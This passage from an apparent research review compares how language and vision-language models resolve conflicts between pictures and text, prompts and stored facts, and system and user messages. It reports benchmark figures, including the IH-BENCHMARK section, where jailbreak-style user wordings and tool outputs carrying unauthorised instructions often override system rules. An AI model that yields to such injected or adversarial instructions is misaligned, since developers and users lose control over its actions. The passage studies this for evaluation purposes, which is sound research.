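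In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller effect in one test of Gemma-3-4B. When one item in a photograph's caption had been changed, the model gave the picture's answer 32 per cent of the time by default and 34 per cent when prompted to use the picture. Naming a source in the question therefore doesn't reliably determine which one the model uses.

The two tests also used different kinds of false text. Hua and colleagues used random labels, so a photograph of a car could get a caption about a horse, while Zhang and colleagues used texts that described a scene much like the one in the picture. LLaVA-OneVision followed the picture in the first test and the text in the second, as expected if it discounts implausible text. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* also reports that this model resolves conflicts in diverse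 ways. But the tests differed in their questions as well, and LLaVA-1.5 often followed even random captions on ImageNet100, so plausibility is a reasonable but unproven explanation for LLaVA-OneVision's results.

Newer vision-language models may favour pictures where older ones favoured text, as Yan and colleagues claim, or they may have been tested with weaker text. Comparing their study with Deng and colleagues' doesn't show which, because no model appears in both and the texts were very different. Deng and colleagues supplied descriptions written to support the wrong answer, whereas Yan and colleagues used bare statements such as "the bird is squawking".

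Subject matter can affect a model's preference more than the choice of sibling does. Dassen and colleagues measured default preferences on four datasets, without telling the models which source to use. Qwen3.5-4B chose the picture's answer 70 per cent of the time on a dataset about the colour, shape, number and position of objects, but 16 per cent of the time on the photographs with one item changed in the caption. For its 2-billion-parameter sibling, the figures were 62 and 36 per cent. Both models favoured the image on the first dataset and the text on the second, so a researcher who used only one would have missed the change. Gemma-3-4B favoured the text on all four datasets.

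Which source a model follows depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave models a polynomial's formula as text and a conflicting graph as a picture, and asked for the roots. Models strongly favoured the formula for straight lines but relied increasingly on the graph from degree two upwards. When asked whether two points in a network were connected, most models relied exclusively on the picture once the network had 32 or more links. Across all the study's tasks, the gap between picture-following and text-following ranged from 57 points in favour of the picture to 85 points in favour of the text.

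Finally, the order of the sources alone can decide which one a model follows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, kept the instruction at the start of the prompt and changed only the order of the picture and the false description. Three models tested on two sets of photographs all followed the picture more often when it came last, by 12 to 28 percentage points. On one set, Idefics3 switched from favouring the description to favouring the picture, which it followed in 41 per cent of conflicts when the picture came first and 68 per cent when it came last.

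Deng and colleagues had reported the opposite effect in a test of Phi-3.5, where text had more influence when it came first. Li and colleagues point out that the instructions and the warning had moved along with the text. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With the original layout, putting the picture last lowered picture-following by 28.6 points. When they kept the instructions and warning ahead of both sources, the same change raised it by 9.5 points. This is good evidence that the earlier result came from the position of the instructions, at least for this model.

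The order of the sources also affects models differently, so it can create or hide a gap between them. When Piao and colleagues gave models a written image, a spoken claim and a text that conflicted, Gemma 4 followed the image in 76 per cent of cases if the image came first, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 12 per cent. When the image came last, the figures were 46 and 44 per cent. A researcher who tested only one of these orders would report a gap of either 64 points or 2. Li and colleagues recommend testing both orders and reporting the average alongside the change between them.

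### Several differences at once

Better tests would make the gaps between models more trustworthy but wouldn't explain them. Deng and colleagues propose one cause, the large imbalance in training data between pure text and text with pictures. They derive an upper bound on a model's expected error for each kind of data. Each bound includes a term for the mismatch between the two kinds, weighted by the other kind's share of the examples. If 90 per cent of the examples are pure text, the mismatch has a weight of 0.9 in the bound for picture data and 0.1 in the bound for text. A model could therefore be less accurate with pictures and rely on text.

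This might explain a general lean towards text, but it does not easily explain differences between siblings. An upper bound on the error does not determine its actual size. Most vision-language models, including some that favour the picture, start from a language model trained on text. The imbalance could explain why two siblings disagree only if it differed between them, and developers seldom publish the figures needed to check.

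Other explanations are also hard to test because the sibling models differ in several ways at once. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision have different encoders, language models and training data. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku differ in size and perhaps in other ways. None of the sibling pairs compared here has a complete public record of its training data, and each model comes from a single training run, so the differences in behavior could also be due to chance.

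The effects of several changes can also partly cancel out. If a new encoder raises picture-following by 40 points and new tuning data lower it by 15, comparing the finished models would show a rise of 25 points, which is not the effect of either change.

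## Released models compared: context against memory

Many of the sibling models that researchers have tested on conflicts between context and memory share a base model, so pretraining data can't explain the differences between them. Some usually answer from memory when a prompt contradicts it, while others usually repeat the prompt's false claim.

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the widest test of this conflict, on 31 models: seven sizes of Pythia, four of OpenAI's GPT-2 series from 2019, the Qwen3 models with and without post-training, and three sizes of Ministral 3, each in a Base, an Instruct and a Reasoning version. Their main prompt is the one about Poland and London from Yu and colleagues. Each model wrote up to ten tokens, which the researchers searched for Warsaw or London. They used 47,299 such prompts about capitals, and between 193 and 532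 prompts each about athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

With no false claim in the prompt, recall across all six kinds of fact rose with size, from 13 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 53 per cent in the largest. Capitals and official languages were much easier than the rest, and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 per cent or more of them. So when one of these models repeats a false claim that Poland's capital is London, it can usually recall Warsaw when the claim is absent. This makes capitals the best of the six topics for studying whether models follow the prompt or their memory, and they also have by far the most prompts.

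### Larger models follow memory more, with exceptions

Across all 31 models and six topics, the rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of following memory was +0.53. (It would be +1 if every larger model followed memory more than every smaller one, and 0 if size made no difference.) The correlation was about +0.8 for sports, authors, headquarters and founders, but only +0.48 for capitals and +0.43 for official languages, the two topics that most models could recall. This suggests that a good part of the size effect on the other topics comes from differences in what the models know rather than in which source they trust.

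The Pythia models are useful here because all sizes trained on the same data. On capitals, they followed memory in 3 per cent of conflicts at 160 million parameters, 15 per cent at 1 billion and 64 per cent at 2.8 billion. The rate then fell to 34 per cent at 6.9 billion and 44 per cent at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues, who first reported that larger models prefer memory, tested sizes only up to 2.8 billion, where the rate peaked.

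The 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the false capital a higher log-probability than the true one in 29 per cent of conflicts, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model did so in 54 per cent. The models therefore lean in opposite directions, though the larger one only slightly. Training data and missing knowledge cannot easily explain this, because both models were trained on the same data and learned most capitals. Model size could explain it, but so could chance, since the comparison includes only one training run at each size.

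A model that rarely answers from memory isn't always relying on what the context claims, either. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false claim to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives no reason to answer London. Pythia's smallest model still favoured the named city in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent before the change. It was apparently copying the city regardless of what the prompt said about it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same change cut the figure from 51 to 9 per cent.

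Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a similar size trend with a different measure. They calculated how much a sentence in the prompt, such as "Tokyo is part of France", raises the probability that a model will write that sentence as its answer. The effect was weaker in larger models in all four families they tested at several sizes: Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. But *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ConflictBank, on which larger models could be more susceptible to conflicting evidence.

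### Two assistants from one base

The clearest disagreement between siblings is in Ministral 3. On capitals, Instruct post-training raised the rate of following memory by an average of 41.4 percentage points over the base models, while Reasoning post-training lowered it by 13.8 points. (Qwen3's post-training lowered it by 10.0.) The next table gives the rates themselves, which are averages over ten equal groups of prompts:

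| Ministral 3 size | Base | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30% | 87% | 8% |
| 8 billion | 43% | 88% | 30% |
| 14 billion | 67% | 89% | 60% |

At 3 billion parameters, two assistants built on the same base model have almost opposite trust orderings. At 14 billion, both follow memory more often than not, though at different rates.

*Ministral 3*, the developers' paper, describes different post-training for the two assistants, although some of their fine-tuning examples came from the same general mixture. The Instruct version learned to imitate a larger model, Mistral Medium 3, on instruction data and then went through preference training. The Reasoning version trained on worked reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning and then preference training.

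Because the two assistants share a base, the gap must have arisen during post-training, but comparing finished models can't show which step caused it. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because Mistral post-trained each size separately, and on capitals the Instruct version moved towards memory and the Reasoning version moved away from it at all three sizes.

Instruct post-training raised the average rate of following memory on all six topics, while Reasoning post-training lowered it on four and raised it slightly on book authors and company founders. The averages also obscure very large changes at some model sizes. On book authors, the rate rose by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral Instruct model and by 32.2 points in its Reasoning sibling, but fell by 59.8 points in the Qwen3 model of the same size. Testing only 8-billion-parameter models on book authors would have suggested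 that both kinds of Ministral post-training favour memory.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. This keeps the prompt identical for base models and assistants, but people don't use assistants this way. The ten-token limit also left the Reasoning models no room to reason. The results are good evidence that post-training changed how the weights respond to a conflict, but weaker evidence of what users of these assistants would see.

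### Terse and coherent claims

The form of the false claim can matter as much as post-training. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Terse prompts gave one false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and then repeated it without the last word. Coherent prompts added supporting details, for example that Messi was drafted into the NBA.

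The table shows how often each model followed the false claim, with two pairs from Fouilhé and colleagues' test on all six topics for comparison:

| Model | Study | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pandere and colleagues | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Pandere and colleagues | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
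| Gemma-3-4B | Pandere and colleagues | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, Instruct | Fouilhé and colleagues | 76% | 44% | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fouilhé and colleagues | 39% | 71% | 97% | 94% |

In Pandere and colleagues' three model families, instruction tuning made models much less likely to accept a terse falsehood in the prompt, though one might expect it to make them more inclined to go along with whatever the prompt contains. Refusals and answers that matched neither candidate explain little of the drop. In Gemma, these rose from 0 to 48 out of 870 prompts.

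With coherent passages, the effect of tuning almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 12 points in Qwen2.5. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the models followed these passages so often that there was little room for them to differ. The remaining difference is easier to see in odds than in percentages. Tuning cut Llama's odds of following a terse claim from about 2.1 to 0.36, a factor of almost 6, and its odds of following a coherent one from about 58 to 21, a factor of almost 3. So tuning probably weakened Llama's tendency to follow coherent passages too, but it still followed almost all of them.

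All 31 of Fouilhé and colleagues' models followed the false claim more often when it came in a coherent passage, but such a passage doesn't always make siblings behave alike. Even then, the Ministral Instruct models followed the claim in only 71 to 76 per cent of cases, while their Base and Reasoning siblings reached 97 per cent at every size.

After post-training, Qwen3-8B became more willing to accept terse claims, the opposite of the change in Pandere and colleagues' models. A third comparison supports this result. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varied how a prompt expressed a belief and found that most base models were at least as likely as their tuned siblings to go along with it. Qwen3-8B was a notable exception, with the tuned version agreeing 18.1 per cent more. Because two studies found this with different prompts, it is probably not specific to one template.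 Training experiments are needed to explain why tuning moves models in different directions.

The scepticism about terse claims may also be limited to certain models or prompts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five much larger assistants by putting a single false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. Many of the facts were obscure, but even for the best-known third, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94 per cent of the time. Pandere and colleagues used smaller models, no chat format and mostly questions about sport, any of which could explain the difference.

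Newer assistants differ in how they respond to longer false evidence. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five of them on multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly without help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on memory most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models, from Qwen and DeepSeek. These models come from different developers, so we can only assume that their training data is similar.

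The plausibility of the evidence also mattered here. Models mostly resisted claims that openly contradicted common knowledge but accepted most of the false documents that the researchers built from specialist questions. In realistic writing tasks, the models pointed out nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

### Is there a stable ordering to explain?

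Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property". Their best evidence comes from asking for the same capital in five ways after the same false claim. With the usual question, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital. When the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the true capital in 95 per cent of cases. The swing between wordings was at most 16 points in the old GPT-2 models but exceeded 80 in some Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, but that figure seems to come from a separate test of the Pythia models, in which wording changed how often they followed the context, rather than memory, by 80 points or more.

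If wording can do this, a trust ordering measured with one prompt might reflect the prompt more than the model. This is a serious objection, but some of these wordings arguably change what the prompt asks for, and a model should switch sources when asked to. "Of course" suggests common knowledge, so Warsaw is a sensible continuation. "I learned that the capital of Poland is", another of the five, points back to the claim just before it. Jeripity Venkata made the request explicit. Models followed the false sentence almost always when told to use only the document, and in 6 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

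The objection also matters less when comparing siblings, because both receive the same wording. Suppose one model follows memory in 10 per cent of conflicts with the first wording and 75 per cent with the second, while its sibling does so in 30 and 95 per cent. Wording changes each model's rate by 65 points, but the sibling follows memory more often with both wordings, and that difference still needs an explanation. If the sibling's rates were 40 and 50 per cent instead, it would follow memory more often with the first wording and less often with the second, so there would be no general difference to explain.

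The published results partly support each possibility. The gap between the Ministral Instruct models and their siblings persisted when the claims changed from terse to coherent, and in most cases when the topic changed. But changing the wording shifted the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model's rate of following memory by 67 percentage points, so with at least one wording it must have followed memory in no more than a third of conflicts. With that wording, its lead over the Reasoning model might be small or absent.

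Even irrelevant text can affect siblings in opposite ways. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim about a capital and the question, Qwen3-4B's base model followed the claim 16 points more often, while the post-trained version followed it 28 points less often. The insertion shifted the gap between the two models by about 45 points.

Jeripity Venkata's results also show that a prompt can hide differences between models. With the false sentence alone, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed it, so their results were within two points of one another. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models differed by up to 65 points. It seems best to treat a model's trust ordering as specific to the kind of prompt tested, and to accept a difference between siblings only when it holds across several wordings.

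### Images against stored knowledge

A picture can also contradict a model's memory. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced photographs of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and found that the picture often overrode what models had learned. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 of these pictures to ask five models what colour the object usually is, so the right answer had to come from memory. When the pictures had their normal colours, all five models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

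When objects had the wrong colours, Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual colour in 18 per cent of cases at 3 billion parameters and 56 per cent at 7 billion, so the smaller model mostly followed the context and the larger one mostly followed its memory. Google's PaliGemma gave the usual colour in 32 per cent of cases at 3 billion parameters and 45 per cent at 10 billion.

Counting questions can instead require a model to rely on the picture over its memory. In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues showed 16 models pictures such as a rabbit with four ears and asked how many ears it had. The models counted correctly in 49.5 per cent of cases and gave the usual number in 39.1 per cent, while people were right in 97.5 per cent. Earlier models did far worse on a similar task in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), counting correctly about 2 per cent of the time when a bird had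 three legs or a mammal had five.

In most of the model families Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models followed the picture more often. In the strawberry test, larger models instead followed memory more. Both results fit the idea that larger siblings are better at using the source the question calls for, rather than more biased toward one source. Gemma 3 is an exception, since its larger versions relied more on the usual number.

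Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradicted their memory, either as ordinary text or as an image of the same words. The score is the rate at which a model followed the images minus the rate at which it followed the text, divided by the sum of the two rates and multiplied by 100. A model that followed 50 per cent of the images and 20 per cent of the texts would score +43.

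Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +43 on one dataset and +23 on another, so it was much more likely to follow the passage over its memory when the passage was an image than when it was plain text. Both LLaVA models had negative scores on both datasets. GPT-4o scored +10 on the first and −15 on the second, so changing only the dataset reversed which form of the passage it followed more.

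## Released models compared: system message against user message

When a system message and a user message conflict, a model has to choose which to obey. Some developers publish the order of authority they intend, so this kind of conflict has an official right answer. Released models vary widely in how often they give that answer, and some obey an instruction less often when it is in the system message than when it is in the user message.

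### The order that developers intend

OpenAI sets out its order in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 has six levels, with the highest first:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec itself, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation.
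3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. Asking for a realistic pirate voice, for example, lifts the default against swearing.
6. No authority: tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages.

OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, but in researchers' tests the system message comes from the developer. A test of "system against user" therefore corresponds to levels 3 and 4.

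To apply the order, a model should collect every instruction in the conversation and give each one the level of the message it came in. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. If the developer asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose, the model should reply in JSON. OpenAI accepts that some developers will restrict their users too much, but expects those developers to lose out to competitors.

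OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking of instructions, called the chain of command, "fundamentally unchanged". Under one addition, preferences that a model infers from a user's earlier conversations must never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

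Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A test that scores each reply on whether it follows a ranking of sources suits a document made of rules better than one about character.

These documents describe what the developers aim for. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

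### Eight models and 41 pairs of instructions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how strongly eight models favor the system message over the user message. They used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions covering language, layout, word choice, tone, sentence structure and content. The pairs range from ordinary choices, such as bulleted or numbered lists, to odd ones, such as leaving out every vowel or writing normally.

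They combined each pair with 50 tasks, such as explaining how photosynthesis works, and ran it in four conditions:

- one instruction in the system message and only the task in the user message;
- one instruction in the user message and no system message;
- opposing instructions in the two messages;
- both instructions in the user message.

The third condition also varied the wording, with five versions each of the system message and the user message. Each model received 114,800 prompts, and in 102,500 of them the system message conflicted with the user message.

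When the system and user messages conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 96 per cent for the model at the other extreme. Every model nearly always obeyed an instruction given alone, so inability to carry out the instructions can't explain a gap this wide.

A preference for particular instructions can't explain the result either, because each pair of instructions is tested both ways round. A model that always wrote with vowels, for example, would follow the system message in exactly half the tests, since the instruction to write normally is in the system message in half of them and in the user message in the other half. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 10 per cent of the time, so it must have changed its behaviour to match the user's instructions.

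The scoring is a weaker part of the comparison. For 27 of the pairs, the automated checker gives a score on a scale, such as the share of verbs in the past tense, and the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each model and pair. They also revised 19 of the 41 checkers after reading samples of the replies. The tense checker still looks for past-tense verbs, so it can count a future-tense reply as present tense. Errors like this could shift a model's rate somewhat, but they could hardly move it from 10 per cent to 96 per cent.

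### The System Authority Delta

A model might follow the user simply because the user's message comes last. To separate the order of the instructions from the authority of the system message, Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculate what they call the System Authority Delta:

SAD = (rate of following the system message) − (rate of following the same instruction when it comes first in the user message)

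Both rates come from prompts with plain wording. The instruction in question comes first in both conditions, since the system message precedes the user's. The conditions differ in whether that instruction has its own message.

Here is an example with invented numbers. One instruction is to write in English and the other to write in Spanish.

| Earlier instruction | Followed when in the system message | Followed when first in the user message |
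|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 65% |
| Spanish | 40% | 25% |
| Average | 60% | 45% |

This model is biased towards English, and averaging over both directions cancels that bias. When both instructions are in a single message, it follows the earlier one only 45 per cent of the time. Moving the earlier instruction into the system message raises that rate to 60 per cent, a delta of +0.15.

A model that always obeyed the last instruction it read would score zero in both columns, so its delta would be zero. It would be useless to a developer who relies on the system message, but it would treat that message no worse than other text. A model with a negative delta does treat it worse.

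The next table gives the delta for all eight models, with the share of replies that commented on the contradiction and the share that contained a refusal:

| Model | System Authority Delta | Comments on the conflict | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% | 0.9% |
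| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% | 6.9% |

The delta also limits what the underlying rates can be. Putting the first instruction in the system message lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed it by 29 percentage points. A rate can't fall below zero, so the model must have followed that instruction at least 29 per cent of the time when both were in the user message. Gemma-4-31B's rate rose by 45 points to at most 100 per cent, so it followed the first instruction at most 55 per cent of the time when both were in the user message. Its obedience to the system message is therefore not just a habit of following whatever comes first.

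Gemma-3-27B happens to provide a check on the measure. Its chat format puts the developer's text into the user's turn, so it receives nearly the same prompt in both conditions. Its measured value is close to zero, as expected if the measure is sound.

About a third of this model's replies mentioned the contradiction. Its near-zero delta shows that the system message made no difference to which instruction it then followed. A model that followed the later instruction nine times in ten could have the same delta, so the delta doesn't support Balp-Straffon and colleagues' description of the choice as roughly a coin flip.

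### Siblings with different deltas

The three Gemma 4 models span roughly a tenfold range in size, and the delta rises with size from −0.03 to +0.19 to +0.45. The smallest doesn't use the system message as a sign of authority, while the largest relies on it more than any other model in the study. None of the three has a clearly negative delta, so they don't settle conflicts in opposite ways, as the two Ministral assistants did over capitals. But a developer who tested an application on the 31-billion-parameter model and then switched to the smallest one to save money would lose the whole effect.

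Size alone doesn't explain the differences in delta. Llama-3.3-70B is almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, yet their deltas differ by only 0.03 and both are strongly negative. Gemma-3-27B is nearly as large as Gemma-4-31B but has a delta near zero, though its chat format may account for that.

Post-training is a more likely cause. Pretraining does little to make a model treat one part of a chat as more authoritative than another, but developers can train their assistants to do so. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4-31B was trained more strongly to do this than its smaller siblings, because it follows the system message more and remarks on the conflict less than Gemma-4-E4B does. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since their study compares finished models and has no information about the data used to train each size. Similar training data within Gemma 4 is therefore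 an assumption. Each model also comes from a single training run.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a positive delta, which fits the company's published ranking. But Google's Gemma-4-31B has a delta more than twice as large, so a developer's published ranking doesn't reliably indicate how its models compare with others.

### Strict wording and social cues

Developers often try to protect an instruction by wording it more forcefully. Four of the five system wordings in the study did this by demanding compliance whatever the user asked, declaring the configuration locked, making the rule part of the assistant's identity or appealing to safety. The user's wordings included a plea, an appeal to helpfulness, a claim that the system's instructions had changed and an adversarial phrasing like those used in jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

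Declaring the configuration locked made gpt-oss-20b follow the system message 27 percentage points more often than plain wording did. This increase is larger than the effect of the system message itself, which is 20 points as measured by the model's delta. The same wording had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

When the user message used the adversarial wording, both Llamas followed the system message in at most 2 per cent of cases. The three models with clearly positive deltas showed no comparable drop. Gemma-4-31B followed the system message at a high rate in all 25 combinations of wording, so pleading and claimed authority had little effect on it.

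This one hostile wording explains little of why Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 per cent of conflicts overall. The wording appears in a fifth of the conflicts. If the model followed the system message in 0 to 2 per cent of those, it must have averaged 12 to 12.5 per cent over the other four user wordings, so it sides with the user even when the user asks politely.

The study can't show whether strict wording and placement in the system message work independently. It varied the wording only when the instructions were in separate messages, and always used plain wording when both were in the user message. The 27 points that gpt-oss-20b gained could come from the strict wording alone, in which case the same sentence might work just as well in the user message. Or the strict wording might help only in the system message. Testing this would require one more condition, with the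 strictly worded instruction placed first in the user message.

Social cues raise the same problem, because a plea or a claim to authority gives a model a reason to favour one instruction regardless of which message contains it. None of the wordings had the user claim expertise, such as being a doctor, so these results don't show whether such a claim can outweigh the system message.

Which side wins also depends heavily on the content of the instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the winner from four facts about the prompt: the pair of instructions, which one was in the system message, and the two wordings. It was right 80 per cent of the time on a sample where guessing would give 50. The figures were 75 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 77 for gpt-oss-20b. A model's overall rate therefore averages over instructions that it treats quite differently.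 Fouilhé and colleagues found something similar for wording in conflicts between context and memory.

### Other benchmarks

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), on which the 41-pair test is partly modelled, covers more kinds of source. It tests compatible and conflicting instructions from system messages, user messages, conversation history and the outputs of tools such as search engines. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' preferences for certain types of instruction override the ranking they are supposed to apply. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite it as evidence that compliance with system instructions is low, which agrees with their own results for the Llamas but not for Gemma-4-31B.

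The broadest recent comparison, *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), reports more favourable results. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts, the user challenges a rule in the system message. In others, the user sets a task and a tool returns text containing an unauthorised instruction. On average, the models upheld the system message against the user in 84.6 per cent of cases, and the user's task against the tool in 69.6 per cent.

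The second figure is more worrying under OpenAI's ranking, which gives users less authority than developers and gives tool output none. Yet the models followed conflicting tool output about twice as often as conflicting user messages.

Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. The overall score weights the two kinds of conflict equally, so a model that upheld the system message 95 per cent of the time and the user's task 45 per cent of the time would score 70, the same as one that scored 70 per cent on both. McCauley and colleagues found that models that perform well against users don't necessarily perform as well against tools.

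The average of 84.6 per cent is hard to compare with the 10 to 96 per cent in the 41-pair test because the models and the conflicts differ. In McCauley and colleagues' test, the system message always contains the rule and the user's message always contains the challenge to it. Many of the rules are prohibitions, such as never using a certain word or discussing a certain topic. A model that gave every prohibition priority over every request, regardless of which message contained the prohibition, would do well on those. The test includes controls in which the user's request is compatible with the rule, and these can reveal a model that refuses too much. But it never puts both instructions in the same message, so it can't isolate the effect of the system message as the System Authority Delta does.

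The benchmark also varies how strictly the system message states its rule. The plainest version gives only the rule. The second adds clauses that forbid getting around it, and the third also includes a refusal for the model to use. Stricter versions helped some models and not others, as they did in the 41-pair test.

The third version is harder to compare with the others because it changes the scoring as well as the wording. Suppose the rule forbids a word and the user asks for it. With the plainest version, a model passes if it answers without using the word. With the third, it must also give the scripted refusal. A model could therefore obey the rule more often as the wording becomes stricter and still score lower.

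### What formatting conflicts leave untested

Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose low-stakes formatting instructions, such as whether to use bullets or numbers, because a program can check them. They leave open whether models settle conflicts about meaning or safety in the same way. McCauley and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. In their conflicts between system and user, models did worst at obeying restrictions on which tools they could call. When the unauthorised instruction came from a tool, several models were better at refusing forbidden actions than at ignoring instructions to change the language or factual content of a reply. A model could therefore handle formatting conflicts better or worse than conflicts over actions, depending on where the conflicting instruction comes from.

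Formatting conflicts also test only the literal wording of an instruction. Under OpenAI's ranking, a developer's instruction overrides a user's request that conflicts with either its wording or its intent. For example, a shop's developer might tell a model to recommend only the shop's own products, and a user might ask for a table comparing their prices with a competitor's. The request doesn't literally contradict the instruction, but the developer might well object. A simple program can't check whether the model judged this correctly, and two careful people might disagree.

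Both studies also give the user only one turn. In a real conversation, a user whose request has failed can rephrase it, explain why it matters or repeat it. If the attempts were independent, a model that upholds the system message in 90 per cent of single attempts would uphold it through five attempts only 59 per cent of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has already refused may become more likely to refuse again or may gradually give in. Siblings with the same single-turn rate could differ in which of these they do.

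## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Training models from scratch on texts that differ in one property, then testing them on conflicts, is more direct than comparing released models. Researchers have done this for conflicts between context and memory, using small models and invented facts.

### In-context and in-weights learning

Some of the first experiments of this kind used handwritten characters instead of facts. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to label a character after eight labelled ones. As in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, a network could recall the label from training (in-weights learning) or copy it from earlier in the input (in-context learning). Copying worked reliably only in "bursty" sequences, where the same character had already appeared three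 times.

The training data strongly affected whether a network learned to rely on the context or on memory. Networks relied more on the context when more of the sequences were bursty, or when the training set had more kinds of character. Most couldn't do both, except when the characters followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The item of rank r appears in proportion to 1/r^α, so with α = 1 the most common item appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Words in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. Networks trained on such data memorised the ten most common characters and still used the context for characters they had never seen.

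In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to 100 times as long. The networks learned to use the context, then gradually came to rely on memory instead, even though the context always contained the right answer. Two saved copies of the same network could therefore favour different sources because one had trained for longer. Moderately skewed data delayed the change, and regularisation seemed to prevent it.

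Neither study measured how often a network followed memory when it conflicted with the context. When the researchers gave familiar characters new labels, they compared only the labels shown in the context, so they could not detect an answer from memory.

### Biographies of invented people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, measured both. They wrote biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on several versions of the text. Each run took four to six hours on one graphics processor.

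They adapted the design from *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which gives several reasons for using such biographies. No fact follows from another, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning. Researchers can control exactly how often each fact appears. Earlier work also found that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large ones do.

Kim and colleagues ran three tests throughout training. In the first, they asked about a person from the training text with no biography in the prompt, which measures recall. In the second, they supplied paragraphs about three unfamiliar people and asked about one of them, which measures use of the context. In the third, they asked about a familiar person after a paragraph that gave false facts about that person. The first two tests serve as checks for the third because each involves only one source.

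When each training document had one paragraph per person, the model learned only to recall. It couldn't use the context at all, so it answered from memory when the two conflicted.

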